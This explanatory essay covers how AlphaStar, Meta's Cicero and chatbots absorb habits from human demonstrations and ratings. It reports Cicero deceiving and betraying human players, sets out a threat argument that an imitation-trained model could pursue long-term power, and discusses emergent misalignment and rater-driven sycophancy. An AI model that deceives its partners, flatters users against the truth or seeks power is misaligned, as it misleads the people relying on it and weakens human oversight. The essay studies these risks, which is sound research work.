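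In the first stage, behavioral cloning, a neural network learned to predict each action in 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%. The researchers then trained it further on 16,000 winning games by players rated above 6200. The resulting network had an average rating of 3699, better than 84% of ranked players. Irpan writes in *An Overdue Post on AlphaStar, Part 2* of having expected compounding error to ruin imitation in such a long game, and of being surprised at how well an earlier version did. Still, the network was far weaker than the winners whose games it was last trained on, and its rating was only slightly above 3500, the minimum for players in the main set of games.

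In the second stage, AlphaStar played against itself. Three main agents, one for each playable race, played each other, their own earlier versions and "exploiter" agents that searched for their weaknesses. The basic reward was 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. After 44 days the main agents had ratings between 5835 and 6275, above 99.8% of ranked players.

Practice changed how the agents played. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), which describes an earlier version, says that agents at first favored "cheesy" strategies, meaning risky early attacks, and later dropped them. Some went on to build more workers than usual to strengthen their economy. DeepMind's researchers have said that human data kept agents from getting stuck on early attacks, which suggests that the attacks were not simply a bad habit copied from people, though people use them too.

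In an exhibition match against the professional Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, AlphaStar kept marching its army back and forth in response to small raids on its base, and lost. This flaw looks more like a gap in training than something copied from skilled players, since the version that played had trained for only seven days.

### Why DeepMind kept human strategies in training

Practice improves only the strategies an agent tries. Choi (2020), in *AlphaStar*, gives the example of attacking with Banshees, flying units that can turn invisible. A player has to scout the opponent's defenses, put up a series of buildings, produce a Banshee, research invisibility, and then move the unit in and out at the right times. Leaving out any step makes the plan worse than not attempting it, so an agent that experiments at random will almost never discover that the full plan works. Choi adds that strategies developed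 without people may be irrelevant against people.

DeepMind therefore used human data in three ways during the second stage:

- Every agent started from the network that had learned to imitate people.
- A penalty discouraged agents from moving too far from that network's action probabilities.
- The researchers summarized the strategy in each replay as a statistic, z, which recorded the first 20 units and buildings and what else the player built or used during the game. The main agents often received a z from a randomly chosen human game and earned extra reward for following it.

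Vinyals and colleagues tested these measures in a simplified setting with one map and one race. The ratings below are on an internal scale where a program that never acts scores 0.

| Training | Rating |
|---|---|
| Self-play without human data | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Imitation, then self-play | 1020 |
| The same, with the penalty | 1400 |
| The same, with the penalty and z | 1540 |

Self-play added 464 points to imitation when a penalty held the agents close to human play, but only 84 when nothing did. The researchers say human data kept a wide variety of strategies in use throughout training. Without it, an agent could forget a strategy that was temporarily unsuccessful and would be unlikely to rediscover it.

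Keeping agents close to human play also preserved some human limits. AlphaStar could select any set of units anywhere on the map, which is harder for a person with a mouse and keyboard. It didn't seem to exploit this ability, and Vinyals and colleagues attribute that to the human data.

### Did AlphaStar copy useless clicks?

Professional StarCraft players perform hundreds of actions a minute, many of them "spam" clicks that repeat a command or switch between groups of units without giving an order. In December 2018, AlphaStar beat MaNa and another professional, Dario "TLO" Wünsch, each by five games to none. Many viewers objected that it had won through bursts of superhuman speed.

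Boing Boing reported that a blogger, Aleksi Pietikäinen, blamed imitation. Pietikäinen argued that AlphaStar had learned spam clicking from the replays and could not unlearn it. Under a strict speed limit, it would have used up its allowed actions on useless clicks, so DeepMind had to relax the limit. AlphaStar then used the extra actions to control its units in battle faster than any person could.

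After AlphaStar played two StarCraft II professionals, DeepMind's researchers said that their agents often spammed commands, such as repeated orders to move, because they had learned from imitating human players. DeepMind also reported that AlphaStar averaged about 280 actions a minute, fewer than either professional, partly because it mimicked human play.

The evidence that spam clicking led to the superhuman bursts is much weaker. A reader in the forum thread *Looks like the Deepmind Starcraft AI relied on superhuman speed after all* pointed out that the original post was, by its own description, partly "pure speculation". *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (Korzekwa, 2019) examined what the players were doing when they were fastest. Early in the second game, MaNa peaked at a rate of 615 actions a minute over five seconds by switching back and forth between his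 workers and his main building. AlphaStar peaked at 495, but in the middle of a battle.

Korzekwa found no spam clicking in AlphaStar's fastest bursts of combat. Six times in the five games, AlphaStar averaged more than 500 actions a minute for over five seconds while fighting. After excluding spam and routine production orders, Korzekwa could not confidently say that anyone in a sample of professional games had exceeded 400 to 450 actions a minute in combat.

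DeepMind's researchers gave a simpler explanation for the generous limit. They said they had based it on statistics from human players, whose totals include useless clicks. A program that saves its actions for battle can stay within such a limit and still take a larger number of useful actions than a person. The researchers also said that agents trained under very low limits did not control individual units in battle. That fits Pietikäinen's account, but it would also happen if controlling individual units takes many actions.

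The later version of AlphaStar reached the top 0.2% of players without superhuman bursts of actions. It was limited to 22 actions every five seconds, not counting repeated commands, and its peak speeds were well below those of people. Raising the limit made agents weaker in tests, possibly because training then focused more on controlling units and less on learning varied strategies.

DeepMind could have tried to delete useless clicks from the replays before training, but repeated clicks can have a purpose, as another reader in the same thread explains. The game plots each unit's route when the player clicks, so clicking again helps keep a group together when something blocks the way. Deleting every repeated command might remove some of the players' skill, just as deleting robot operators' small movements did. Training one agent on the original replays and another on filtered ones would show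 how much of the habit came from the players and whether it mattered.

### Cicero and the pull toward human play

Diplomacy has seven players, each controlling a European power on the eve of the First World War. Players negotiate in private and then submit their moves at the same time. Nothing forces them to keep their promises. Meta's program Cicero, the subject of Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, learned from games and messages on the website webDiplomacy.net. It chooses its moves and messages in several steps:

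1. A model trained by behavioral cloning predicts what each player will do, given the board and the conversation so far.
2. A planning program looks for moves that do well against those predictions, with a penalty for departing from what a person would do.
3. A language model trained on people's messages writes messages that fit the planned moves.
4. Filters discard messages that make no sense or would hurt Cicero's position.

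The penalty matters because winning depends on cooperation. A program that practiced only with copies of itself could develop conventions that people don't understand or accept.

Let τ(a) be the probability that the cloned model gives to action a, and Q(a) the action's expected payoff. The planner looks for probabilities π(a) that maximize

Σₐ π(a)·Q(a) − λ·(divergence of π from τ)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty and the divergence is the same Kullback–Leibler measure as in behavioral cloning. When the payoffs are fixed, the solution is

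π(a) = τ(a)·e^(Q(a)/λ) / Σ_b τ(b)·e^(Q(b)/λ)

With a very large λ, the program copies people. As λ approaches 0, it simply picks the action with the highest payoff among those that people might take. (In the actual game payoffs depend on what the other players do, so the planner has to recalculate them repeatedly.)

Suppose that people in some position betray an ally 10% of the time. If betrayal is worth the same as loyalty, the planner also betrays 10% of the time. If betrayal is worth λ more, the planner betrays 23% of the time, and if it is worth 3λ more, 69%. The penalty therefore preserves human habits that barely affect the payoff, but not those that greatly reduce it. AlphaStar's penalty should have a similar effect, which may be why harmless extra clicks survived its training.

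Cicero played 40 games of Diplomacy in an anonymous online league. It scored more than twice the average of its human opponents and ranked in the top 10% of players who played more than one game.

### Did Cicero learn to deceive?

Skilled Diplomacy players deceive each other, so a program that copied them faithfully would too. Meta tried to prevent this in Cicero by training its language model on a "truthful" subset of the players' messages and tying what it wrote to the moves it was planning. Meta's researchers described Cicero as "largely honest and helpful", and one said it would never intentionally backstab its allies.

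Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, dispute this using transcripts of Cicero's games. In one game, Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to move into the North Sea. It then told England that it would defend England if anyone invaded there, and reported to Germany once England believed it. Park and colleagues argue that a change of plan can't explain this, because Cicero had agreed to the attack before reassuring England.

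In other cases, Cicero abandoned agreements when they stopped being useful. When a person asked why it had broken a non-aggression pact, it replied that it had expected the person to betray it first.

These transcripts show that Meta's measures did not make Cicero reliably honest. Tying messages to planned moves can make a statement about the next move accurate when Cicero sends it. It doesn't make Cicero keep an agreement after a better move appears, and it gives little control over a promise to help if someone else attacks. The North Sea reassurance may have come from the language model, which had learned from people who reassured neighbors before attacking them, but the transcripts can't show whether it did.

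Copying better explains another of Cicero's false messages. After a technical failure took Cicero offline for ten minutes, a player asked where it had been, and it answered that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. A model trained on people's messages would produce such an excuse even if it brought no advantage, though Park and colleagues suggest that the lie may have helped Cicero by making it seem human. The people who wrote similar messages may have been telling the truth, just as the experts were when they wrote the accurate biographies from which a language model learned to invent dates.

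### Measuring Cicero's deception and persuasion

A few transcripts can't show how often Cicero deceived people compared with how often people deceived each other. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) reports on 24 new games, each with two to four people and with Cicero playing the remaining powers. Cicero won 20 of them.

The researchers recorded everyone's planned moves before the negotiations and used software to extract proposed moves from the messages. They counted a commitment as broken when a player promised a move and then didn't make it, and persuasion as successful when the recipient made a suggested move that wasn't in their original plan.

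| Sender and recipient | Messages with a broken commitment | Successful attempts at persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Person to person | 1.5% | 21.1% |
| Person to Cicero | 1.2% | 8.6% |
| Cicero to person | 0.8% | 10.9% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 0.6% | 7.0% |

By these measures, Cicero broke fewer commitments than people did and was about half as good at persuading them. People still marked 14.4% of its messages as lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other people. But they were poor at spotting lies, and correctly identified only five among the 2,276 messages they received from each other.

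The figures for broken commitments are rough. When the researchers checked a sample, only about half of the cases the software flagged were real, and the software missed more than a quarter of the real ones. It also checked only promises about specific moves, so it would miss a player who agreed to an alliance and then betrayed it. Cicero's low rate is therefore compatible with the betrayals that Park and colleagues describe.

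The persuasion figures have a different problem, which is that the players knew a program was taking part and could usually tell by the end of a game which powers it controlled. They may have ignored good suggestions because Cicero made them. They also labeled about 5% of their own messages to Cicero as deliberate lies, compared with 2% of their messages to each other.

Cicero seems to win mainly through its choice of moves, with little help from the way it talks. Wongkamjan and colleagues ran 180 games in which all seven players were copies of Cicero but only three could send messages. The most helpful kind of message added an estimated 0.2 supply centers, the territories that decide the game, and the true effect could have been zero. Playing France instead of Russia added 2.8. These games don't show how much messages help against people.

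The results suggest that Meta's selection of training messages and control over what Cicero wrote reduced the deception it copied but did not eliminate it. Better evidence would come from comparing Cicero with a version that has the same planner but was trained on all the messages, including the deceptive ones.

Even a large difference between the two versions would not mean that deception always comes from human examples. Park and colleagues also discuss Pluribus, a poker program that bluffed people into folding. It learned by playing against copies of itself, without any human games, and bluffed because bluffing helps win at poker. AlphaStar learned to feint, sending units toward one place to distract from an attack elsewhere. People do this too, but since feints help win games, AlphaStar could have learned them from either stage of its training.

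### When the demonstrator is a planner

Meta gave Cicero its planning program and its goal of winning. Some AI safety researchers worry that a model could acquire both from imitation alone. Their argument has three steps:

1. People often choose actions by planning toward an aim. A flexible model that favors simple explanations may predict those actions best by learning to plan as well, because a planning procedure can be simpler than a long list of what to do in each situation.
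2. The model is unlikely to learn exactly the same procedure or the same aim.
3. It may therefore pursue an aim that the demonstrator never had, and do so competently.

Suppose a model learns from the decisions of a manager who plans only to the end of the year. If planning ten years ahead would have led to the same decisions in every recorded case, no one could tell from the records how far ahead the manager planned. A model that learned to plan ten years ahead would look like a perfect copy. But because money and influence help with almost any long-term aim, in a new situation the model might gather more of them than the manager would have had any use for.

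This flaw arises differently from those in the earlier cases. The manager has no bad habit to pass on, so deleting poor decisions from the records would not help. More records would help only if they included situations where the two kinds of planning lead to different decisions.

Developers could avoid copying long-term planning by training a model only on small tasks that it can learn almost exactly, and combining many of these steps to do something larger. The problem could return if they trained another model to imitate the combined system, since that system would itself be planning.

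Developers could also train a second model to distinguish the copy's actions from the person's. If the copy tried to seize a laboratory by force, the difference would be obvious, because the person never did that. Catching subtler schemes would be harder and might require giving the second model access to the copy's internal workings. Skeptics doubt that anyone will soon imitate a person so closely.

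Others point out that a copy of a person might think much faster than the person but would not be fundamentally more intelligent. This limits what a flawed copy could do, at least until developers train it further with reinforcement learning, as DeepMind did with AlphaStar.

The game agents provide little evidence either way. After its first stage of training, AlphaStar had learned only to predict people's next actions, yet it could play whole games better than most players. It may have learned to plan, or just which actions usually follow which situations. In chess, adding a search of future moves made Maia worse at predicting people, so a good copy of someone who thinks ahead may not need to search the way chess engines do. Cicero's betrayals aren't evidence for the argument, because its planner and its goal did not come from imitation. A better test would put a copy in situations where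 short-term and long-term planning lead to different actions, and compare its choices with those of the person it learned from.

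## Annotators whose views differ, and the models trained on their work

AlphaStar and Cicero learned from people who were trying to win, and the result of each game showed how well their choices had worked. Annotators who judge text have no such result to check their ratings against, and two careful people can disagree about whether the same chatbot answer is offensive. If most of the ratings come from people with similar views, a model may learn those views as if they were part of the task.

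### Datasets that a few people wrote

In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) examined three datasets that paid online workers had written for training and testing language models. OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA contain multiple-choice questions about science and everyday life. For MNLI, workers read a sentence and wrote another that followed from it, contradicted it or did neither. The researchers trained BERT, a language model from 2018, on each dataset twice. The second time, each example included a code identifying its writer.

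| Dataset | Writers | Share by the top five | Accuracy without code | Accuracy with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 84 | 53% | 52.2% | 56.4% |
| CommonsenseQA | 132 | 70% | 53.6% | 55.3% |
| MNLI | 380 | 22% | 82.9% | 84.5% |

The code contains no information about science or everyday life, so it can help only if writers have habits that give away the answer. Suppose one worker usually makes the right option longer than the wrong ones. A model that knows who wrote the question can pick the longest option without understanding any of them. (The gain on CommonsenseQA was small enough to be chance.)

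A model doesn't need a code identifying each writer to learn that writer's habits if it can recognize the writer from the text. Geva and colleagues trained BERT to recognize writers this way. On a measure where 1 is perfect, it scored between 0.76 and 0.91 for the five most productive CommonsenseQA writers, but below 0.5 for the most productive MNLI writers.

A model that relies on the habits of the writers in its training data should do worse on examples by new writers. On OpenBookQA, accuracy on questions by five small groups of new writers was 12 to 23 percentage points lower than on random samples of the same size. Results on the other two datasets were mixed. To check whether some writers wrote harder questions, the researchers withheld all of one prolific writer's questions from training, then added up to 30% of them to the training data. Accuracy on the remaining questions rose by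 10 to 20 points in both multiple-choice datasets, which wouldn't happen if the questions were just hard. Accuracy barely changed on MNLI, perhaps because MNLI is far larger and depends less on a few people.

### Habits that start with the instructions

Some of these habits may come from the researchers who hired the workers. In *Don't Blame the Annotator* (2022), Parmar, Mishra and colleagues, including Geva, examined the sample questions in the instructions given to workers for 14 datasets. On average, 73% of a dataset's sample questions followed one short pattern of words, and so did about 61% of the questions workers then wrote. In a dataset about the duration of events, all three sample questions used "how long", and so did 88% of the workers' questions, although there are many other ways to ask.

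For two of the datasets, Parmar and colleagues compared questions collected with and without samples in the instructions. The pattern was much rarer without the samples, which suggests that it wasn't just the natural way to phrase such questions.

Models trained only on questions that fit the pattern often did badly on the others. On DROP, a dataset of questions about numbers in a passage, a model scored 76 on questions that fit the pattern and 32 on those that didn't. Training on the full dataset closed this gap, and larger models were generally less sensitive to the patterns.

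A swap test will miss a habit that both groups of annotators picked up from the same instructions. To find it, the experimenter would have to change the instructions and keep the annotators the same.

### Training on different groups' ratings

In the swap test described earlier, Ali and colleagues gave all 1,095 participants the same instructions. Each person rated five chatbot answers for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, helpfulness and stereotypical bias, which produced 27,375 ratings. The prompts all concerned gender, and many were hostile. The researchers generated the answers with a model that had no safety filter, sometimes telling it to answer as an empathetic person or as someone who believes in patriarchy. People who rated the same answer for the same quality gave different ratings 85% of the time.

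Some of the disagreement followed group lines. After adjusting for the participants' other traits, Ali and colleagues found that:

- Men rated answers 18% less toxic and 21% less stereotypically biased than women did.
- Conservatives rated answers 27% more emotionally aware and 28% more sensitive than liberals did.
- Black participants rated answers 44% more emotionally aware and 58% more sensitive than White participants did.
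- People aged 51 to 60 rated answers 41% less helpful than people aged 18 to 30 did.

These percentages are differences in odds, which make the gaps sound larger than they are. If a woman has a 50% chance of calling an answer toxic, the 18% gap means a comparable man has about a 45% chance. Germans and Americans did not differ significantly on any of the five qualities.

The researchers then tuned seven models on each group's ratings. They used toxicity ratings to compare women with men, and ratings of emotional awareness to compare political and racial groups. The resulting models differed by 3 to 5 percentage points.

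The gaps in average ratings can't fully explain the gaps between the models. The researchers used DPO, which trains a model on pairs of answers where one is rated better than the other. If men had rated every answer one step less toxic than women did, the same answer would still have been preferred in almost every pair. For the models to differ, men and women must have ranked some answers differently or disagreed among themselves to different degrees, or the answers each group happened to see must have differed in a way that affected training.

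### Design choices that mattered as much

Ali and colleagues also varied the training procedure and scored the models' toxicity from 0 to 1. The table compares the results. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning that has the model write several answers to a prompt and rewards the better ones.

| Change | Effect on toxicity |
|---|---|
| Women's ratings instead of men's | −0.035 |
| A five-point scale instead of a yes-or-no scale | −0.044 |
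| Every rating instead of a majority vote | −0.084 |
| DPO instead of GRPO | −0.139 |

The result for majority voting is surprising given that a vote among weak chess players made a model stronger than any of them. But a chess position usually has a best move, whereas the number of people who find an answer offensive is useful information in itself. If one rater in three calls an answer toxic, a majority vote records it as harmless, the same as an answer nobody objected to.

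Voting also replaces about three ratings of each answer with one, but this loss of training data can't fully explain why it reduced toxicity less. Averaging the ratings also leaves one per answer, yet it reduced toxicity by 0.229, nearly as much as keeping every rating (0.242) and much more than voting (0.158). Keeping only the answers on which all raters agreed reduced toxicity the least, by 0.039, but it also discarded most of the data.

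### How far the experiment passes the swap test

The experiment meets the main requirements of a swap test, but it has four weaknesses:

- **Different answers.** The study had 138 Black participants, who could supply at most 690 ratings of emotional awareness, spread over 1,761 answers. If the researchers matched these with 690 ratings by White participants, and chance decided who saw what, then only about a third of the answers in one group's data also appeared in the other's.
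- **Only one sample of each group.** The results were consistent across seven models, but all seven learned from the same two sets of ratings. They are therefore not seven independent tests. Training on two random samples of the same group would show how large a gap chance can produce.
- **An AI judge.** GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, scored the tuned models' answers. It agreed with human experts 85% of the time on a check of 50 answers. If its idea of toxicity is closer to the typical woman's than to the typical man's, it will prefer the model that learned from women.
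- **Overlapping traits.** Groups that differ in politics may also differ in age, sex or religion. A gap between two models can come from the people behind them without coming from the trait that the researchers used to sort them.

Because of these weaknesses, the size of each gap is uncertain, and "better" in these results means only closer to what GPT-4o-mini rates highly.

### Do a group's tastes spread to other subjects?

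A group's influence would be more worrying if it extended to subjects its members never rated. Ali and colleagues found no sign of this between their two measures, toxicity and emotional awareness. Models trained on women's toxicity ratings did not differ in measured emotional awareness from those trained on men's. Training on liberals' or White participants' ratings of emotional awareness did not change toxicity either.

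Tuning on toxicity ratings from all annotators raised emotional awareness by 0.068, almost as much as tuning on ratings of emotional awareness itself (0.083). So the two qualities overlap, but the difference between annotator groups was too small, or too specific to one quality, to show up in both.

Researchers at Stanford looked for a more distant kind of spread, which they called subliminal preference transfer. The name refers to an earlier finding by Anthropic that a model with a hidden fondness for owls could pass it to another model through lists of numbers. The Stanford researchers wondered whether human raters might pass on their opinions in a similar way. They used a public collection of rated chatbot conversations, PRISM, and kept only conversations on neutral subjects. With about 600 pairs of answers per country, they tuned four copies of a small language model on ratings from the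 United States, the United Kingdom, Chile and Mexico, and tested three hypotheses:

1. *The models would write in different styles.* The researchers compared the American and British models' writing on 22 features and found reliable but small differences in three. The American model used more colons and a slightly wider vocabulary, and the British model used more question marks.
2. *Each model's opinions would be closest to those of its own country.* On questions from international surveys, the American and British models matched their own countries about 0.02 better than the others, on a scale from 0 to 1. The Chilean and Mexican models matched theirs 0.03 and 0.02 worse. None of these differences was distinguishable from zero.
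3. *A program could tell from a text's style which country's raters had trained its author.* It chose correctly between the American and British models 53% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

The first result is weak support for a difference in style, because about one feature in 22 would pass the researchers' test by chance. The study found no good evidence for the other two hypotheses. The small advantage of the American and British models has a simpler explanation than their raters' influence. All four models' answers were closer to American and British opinion than to Chilean or Mexican opinion, so a model tuned on American or British ratings would seem to match its own country well. The shared lean probably came from pretraining. Still, a test with a half-billion-parameter model and 600 pairs of answers may be too small to detect a subtle effect.

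### When narrow training changes much more

In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) saw larger changes, but they did not match the group that the training data represented. Terry trained two copies of a 32-billion-parameter model to name a favorite sports team, one on 99 examples of teams in the American South and the other on 98 examples of teams in coastal states. Terry expected the first to become more conservative and the second more liberal.

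Tuning changed both models' political answers a great deal. Asked to rate its support for gay marriage from 0 to 9, the original model almost always answered 9, but both tuned models sometimes answered 1. The original model rated its support for ICE, the U.S. immigration enforcement agency, at 5, while the tuned models often chose 0. But the two tuned models changed in much the same way, with no clear lean to the left or right.

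Comparison with the coastal model makes it unlikely that the Southern model occasionally opposed gay marriage because it had absorbed a Southern attitude along with the teams. Terry suggests that the training may have taught both models to state opinions, which the original usually denied having, or may have made them less coherent. When asked why it had rated its support for abortion at 9, the coastal model once replied, "Shafts of anxiety drive taco ingredient selection".

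In other experiments, narrow training has changed a model's wider behavior in a more orderly way. Terry describes work from 2025 in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on insecure code, and the models began to misbehave on subjects unrelated to programming. This effect, called emergent misalignment, has also followed training on risky financial advice and on examples of cheating to earn a reward. Researchers suspect that the model detects malicious intent behind the examples and generalizes from it.

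This could explain why models generalize more broadly from bad examples than from a group's tastes. Insecure code and reckless advice both suggest an author who doesn't mind causing harm. Ratings by Mexicans or conservatives suggest a single kind of person less clearly, because members of each group disagree with one another and often agree with outsiders.

If the explanation is right, annotators could also give a model a flaw that none of them has. A programmer who leaves a security hole out of ignorance may write the same code as one who does it on purpose. A model that infers malice from the code could then become malicious, even if the programmers had only made mistakes.

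### Whose opinions do reward models resemble?

Another way to look for raters' influence is to start with finished reward models and ask whose opinions they match. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, did this with seven publicly available models and 493 questions from American opinion surveys. Elle had each model score every possible answer to a question, then turned the scores into percentages. An answer with score r received the share

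e^r / Σ e^r

where the sum covers all the answers to that question. Elle compared these shares with the answers of 60 groups of people. The models came closest to people from the American South and people with less formal education. They also tended to agree on which groups they matched better, with an average correlation of 0.67 between their rankings of the groups.

This doesn't show that Southerners supplied the ratings. A reward model may, for example, score all the answers to a survey question about the same. Its shares will then be nearly equal, and it will seem to resemble whichever group is most evenly divided, whatever its members believe.

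The base model is another possible source. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) compared ten reward models built from either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. Two of them came from the same developer and had learned from the same preference data. For the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", the one built from Gemma gave its highest scores to variations of "Love", and the one built from Llama to variations of "Freedom".

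Across 27 such questions, the Llama-based models ranked words about achievement and ability higher than the Gemma-based models did, and words about love and friendship lower. The same contrast appeared in the pretrained versions of Llama and Gemma, before any rater had influenced them. Christian and colleagues also trained their own reward models from both bases on identical data, and the difference was surprisingly durable.

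Their experiment reverses the swap test by keeping the same raters and changing the base model. Their result is consistent with the earlier finding that a language model's cognitive biases depend more on its pretraining than on its fine-tuning data. An opinion in a reward model is therefore poor evidence about the people who rated its training data, unless someone has also tried different raters with the same base model.

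### Why annotators apply different safety rules

Even when a difference does come from the raters, the ratings alone don't reveal why people disagreed. Asking them to explain each decision is expensive, and people often can't report accurately how they decided. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, instead worked out the rules that annotators seemed to follow, much as Goldberg had worked out the weights that psychologists gave to test scores:

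1. Make a list of things that a conversation might contain, such as a false claim or a change of subject by the chatbot, and have a language model mark which ones are present.
2. For each annotator, find a short set of rules that reproduces that person's labels. A rule might mark a conversation as unsafe if the user makes a false claim and the chatbot changes the subject.
3. Compare each person's rules with rules that reproduce the labels of safety experts.

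The researchers first tried the method on AI annotators. The rules correctly predicted 71% to 83% of the annotators' labels on new examples. The researchers had also told one AI annotator to treat weapons as safe and another to treat drugs as safe, and the rules revealed this difference.

Oesterling and colleagues then studied 123 people who had each labeled the same 350 conversations, in which users tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something harmful. They found three sources of disagreement:

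- **Misunderstanding the task.** Some people marked a conversation as unsafe because of what the user had said, although their job was to judge only the chatbot's reply.
- **Unclear instructions.** Some people thought it unsafe for the chatbot to change the subject without objecting to a harmful remark, or to ask a friendly follow-up question about it. The experts accepted both, but the instructions didn't clearly cover either case.
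- **Different values.** In one conversation, a user insisted that the Earth is flat, and the chatbot talked kindly about the wonders of nature before asking about Mount Everest. Millennials tended to call this reply unsafe, while older people were more likely to accept it.

The evidence for the third source is the weakest. With only 350 conversations, a rule that separates two groups may rest on very few examples, and some of the rules differed only in the reasons for labels both groups agreed on. The researchers don't claim that age or education caused the differences. They also point out that unclear instructions are hard to separate from differing values, because making an instruction clearer often means choosing between values.

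Training doesn't distinguish between these sources, but the form of the data can affect how much harm they do. If annotators blame the chatbot for a user's offensive question, a safety filter trained on their labels may block polite refusals to such questions. A reward model trained on comparisons is less likely to have this problem, because both answers in a pair respond to the same question and annotators would penalize both equally for it.

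Most of the groups in the study had rules that flagged some conversations as unsafe when the majority of annotators considered them safe. A model trained on majority votes would miss these concerns. Oesterling and colleagues suggest adding the groups' own rules to the majority's, so that the system flags anything any group considers harmful. That would keep minorities from being outvoted, but it would also carry over any group's misunderstandings and could block many answers that most people find harmless.

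### When is a difference a flaw?

To call one group's ratings flawed, we need to know what the developers wanted from the annotators. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* describes three possible roles:

- **Extension.** Annotators apply the designers' own judgment to cases that the designers have no time to consider. They should answer as the designers would, and the designers can overrule them freely.
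- **Evidence.** Annotators help the designers find something out. It may be a fact, such as whether a statement is true, or it may be what a community thinks.
- **Authority.** Annotators make the decision themselves, as a representative sample of the public. Their answers count because of whom they represent, even if the designers disagree.

The paper recommends a role for each of the questions below. The last column follows from the definitions.

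| Question | Role of the annotators | What would be a flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Should the chatbot sound excited or neutral? | Extension | Annotators depart from the designers' taste |
| Is this dose of medicine correct? | Evidence about a fact | Annotators are wrong about the dose |
| Is it offensive to repeat offensive words from popular music? | Evidence about a community | The annotators are unlike the community |
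| Should the chatbot say who won a disputed election or decline to answer? | Authority | The annotators don't represent the public |

By this reasoning, neither the men nor the women in Ali and colleagues' study were mistaken about toxicity in general. The study defined toxic language as rude, disrespectful or threatening, and what counts as rude depends largely on a community's standards. The flaw would be to train a chatbot on only the men's or only the women's ratings and present the result as everyone's standard. Medical advice is different. In another conversation that Oesterling and colleagues examined, a chatbot suggested tea for a cough. College graduates called the reply unsafe, and people with less education called it safe. If they disagreed about whether tea was adequate treatment, at least one group was wrong. The annotators who judged the user's words instead of the chatbot's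 made a mistake, whatever their role.

The same rating can therefore be an error in one project and a legitimate view in another. Removing annotators who often disagree with the designers makes sense if the annotators are supposed to extend the designers' judgment, but it defeats the purpose if they are supposed to represent a community. Combining ratings by majority vote suits a question of fact better than a question about how many people would take offense.

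Developers often leave it unclear whose standards annotators should apply. OpenAI's instructions for InstructGPT asked annotators to make sure that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". As the paper points out, annotators could have taken this to mean harmless by the company's standards, by the public's or by their own. Some of the disagreement in such data may come from annotators applying different standards because the instructions were unclear.

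The paper proposes separate procedures for separate qualities, so that experts might judge accuracy while a representative sample of the public judges political questions. It leaves open how to weigh the results when the qualities conflict. People can also disagree about which category a question belongs in. Someone who cares about the chatbot's manners could see the reply about Mount Everest as a matter of taste, while someone who thinks it leaves the user misinformed could see it as a factual failure.

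The role also determines who is responsible for the result. If a company describes its annotators as representatives of the public but keeps only those who agree with its staff, the model still learns the company's views, and the company is responsible for them.

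## Raters who prefer agreement, length and familiarity

Annotators recruited from every part of the public would still have the tastes that most people share. Many people like an answer better when it agrees with them, is longer or sounds confident. A model trained on their ratings learns to serve these tastes, and training can push it much further in that direction than the raters' choices would suggest.

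### How a slight preference becomes a strong habit

The Bradley-Terry formula described earlier links raters' choices to a reward model's scores. If raters prefer answer A to answer B with probability p, the gap between the two scores is

r_A − r_B = ln(p / (1 − p))

If raters pick the answer that agrees with the user 55 times in 100, the reward model scores it higher than the alternative by ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20.

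When developers train a chatbot against these scores, the ideal result has the same form as the formula for Cicero's planner. If π₀(y) is the starting probability of answer y, the trained chatbot gives it a probability proportional to

π₀(y)·e^(β·r(y))

where β is larger when the penalty for straying from the starting point is weaker. Training therefore multiplies the odds of agreeing by e^(β × gap). Suppose a chatbot starts out agreeing with a user's false claim 20% of the time, all agreeing answers get one score, and all corrections get another. The table shows how often it agrees after training.

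| Strength of training (β) | Raters pick agreement 51% of the time | 55% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | 23% | 27% |
| 5 | 23% | 41% | 65% |
| 10 | 27% | 65% | 94% |
| 20 | 36% | 93% | over 99% |

With strong training, raters who lean only slightly toward agreement produce a chatbot that almost always agrees.

Counting raters' choices can mislead because scores vary from answer to answer. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* shows that weak training increases agreement if agreeing answers score higher on average than corrections. Suppose a chatbot can give one agreeing answer or ten equally likely corrections, nine ordinary and one excellent. Raters prefer the agreeing answer to each ordinary correction 57% of the time, but to the excellent one only 2% of the time. They therefore choose agreement in slightly more than half of all comparisons. But the agreeing answer scores 0.14 lower than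 the corrections on average, because it scores only slightly above the ordinary ones and far below the excellent one, so weak training will make the chatbot agree less.

The paper also measured how often real reward models favor agreement. For each of many questions in which a user suggested a wrong answer, a language model wrote 64 replies that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave the endorsements a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. When a chatbot wrote several replies and kept the highest-scoring one, increasing the number of replies made it more sycophantic on those questions and less sycophantic on the others.

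### What raters actually preferred

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known study of sycophancy in preference data. The researchers first showed that five chatbots, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, adjusted their feedback, answers and corrections to suit the user. To see whether raters had encouraged this, they took 15,000 pairs of answers from a dataset Anthropic had used for training. They had GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, then used a statistical model to estimate how much each feature affected the raters' choices.

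Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which answer raters chose, though not always the best. Raters also favored truthful answers. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, but the table above shows that a preference of this size can be enough.

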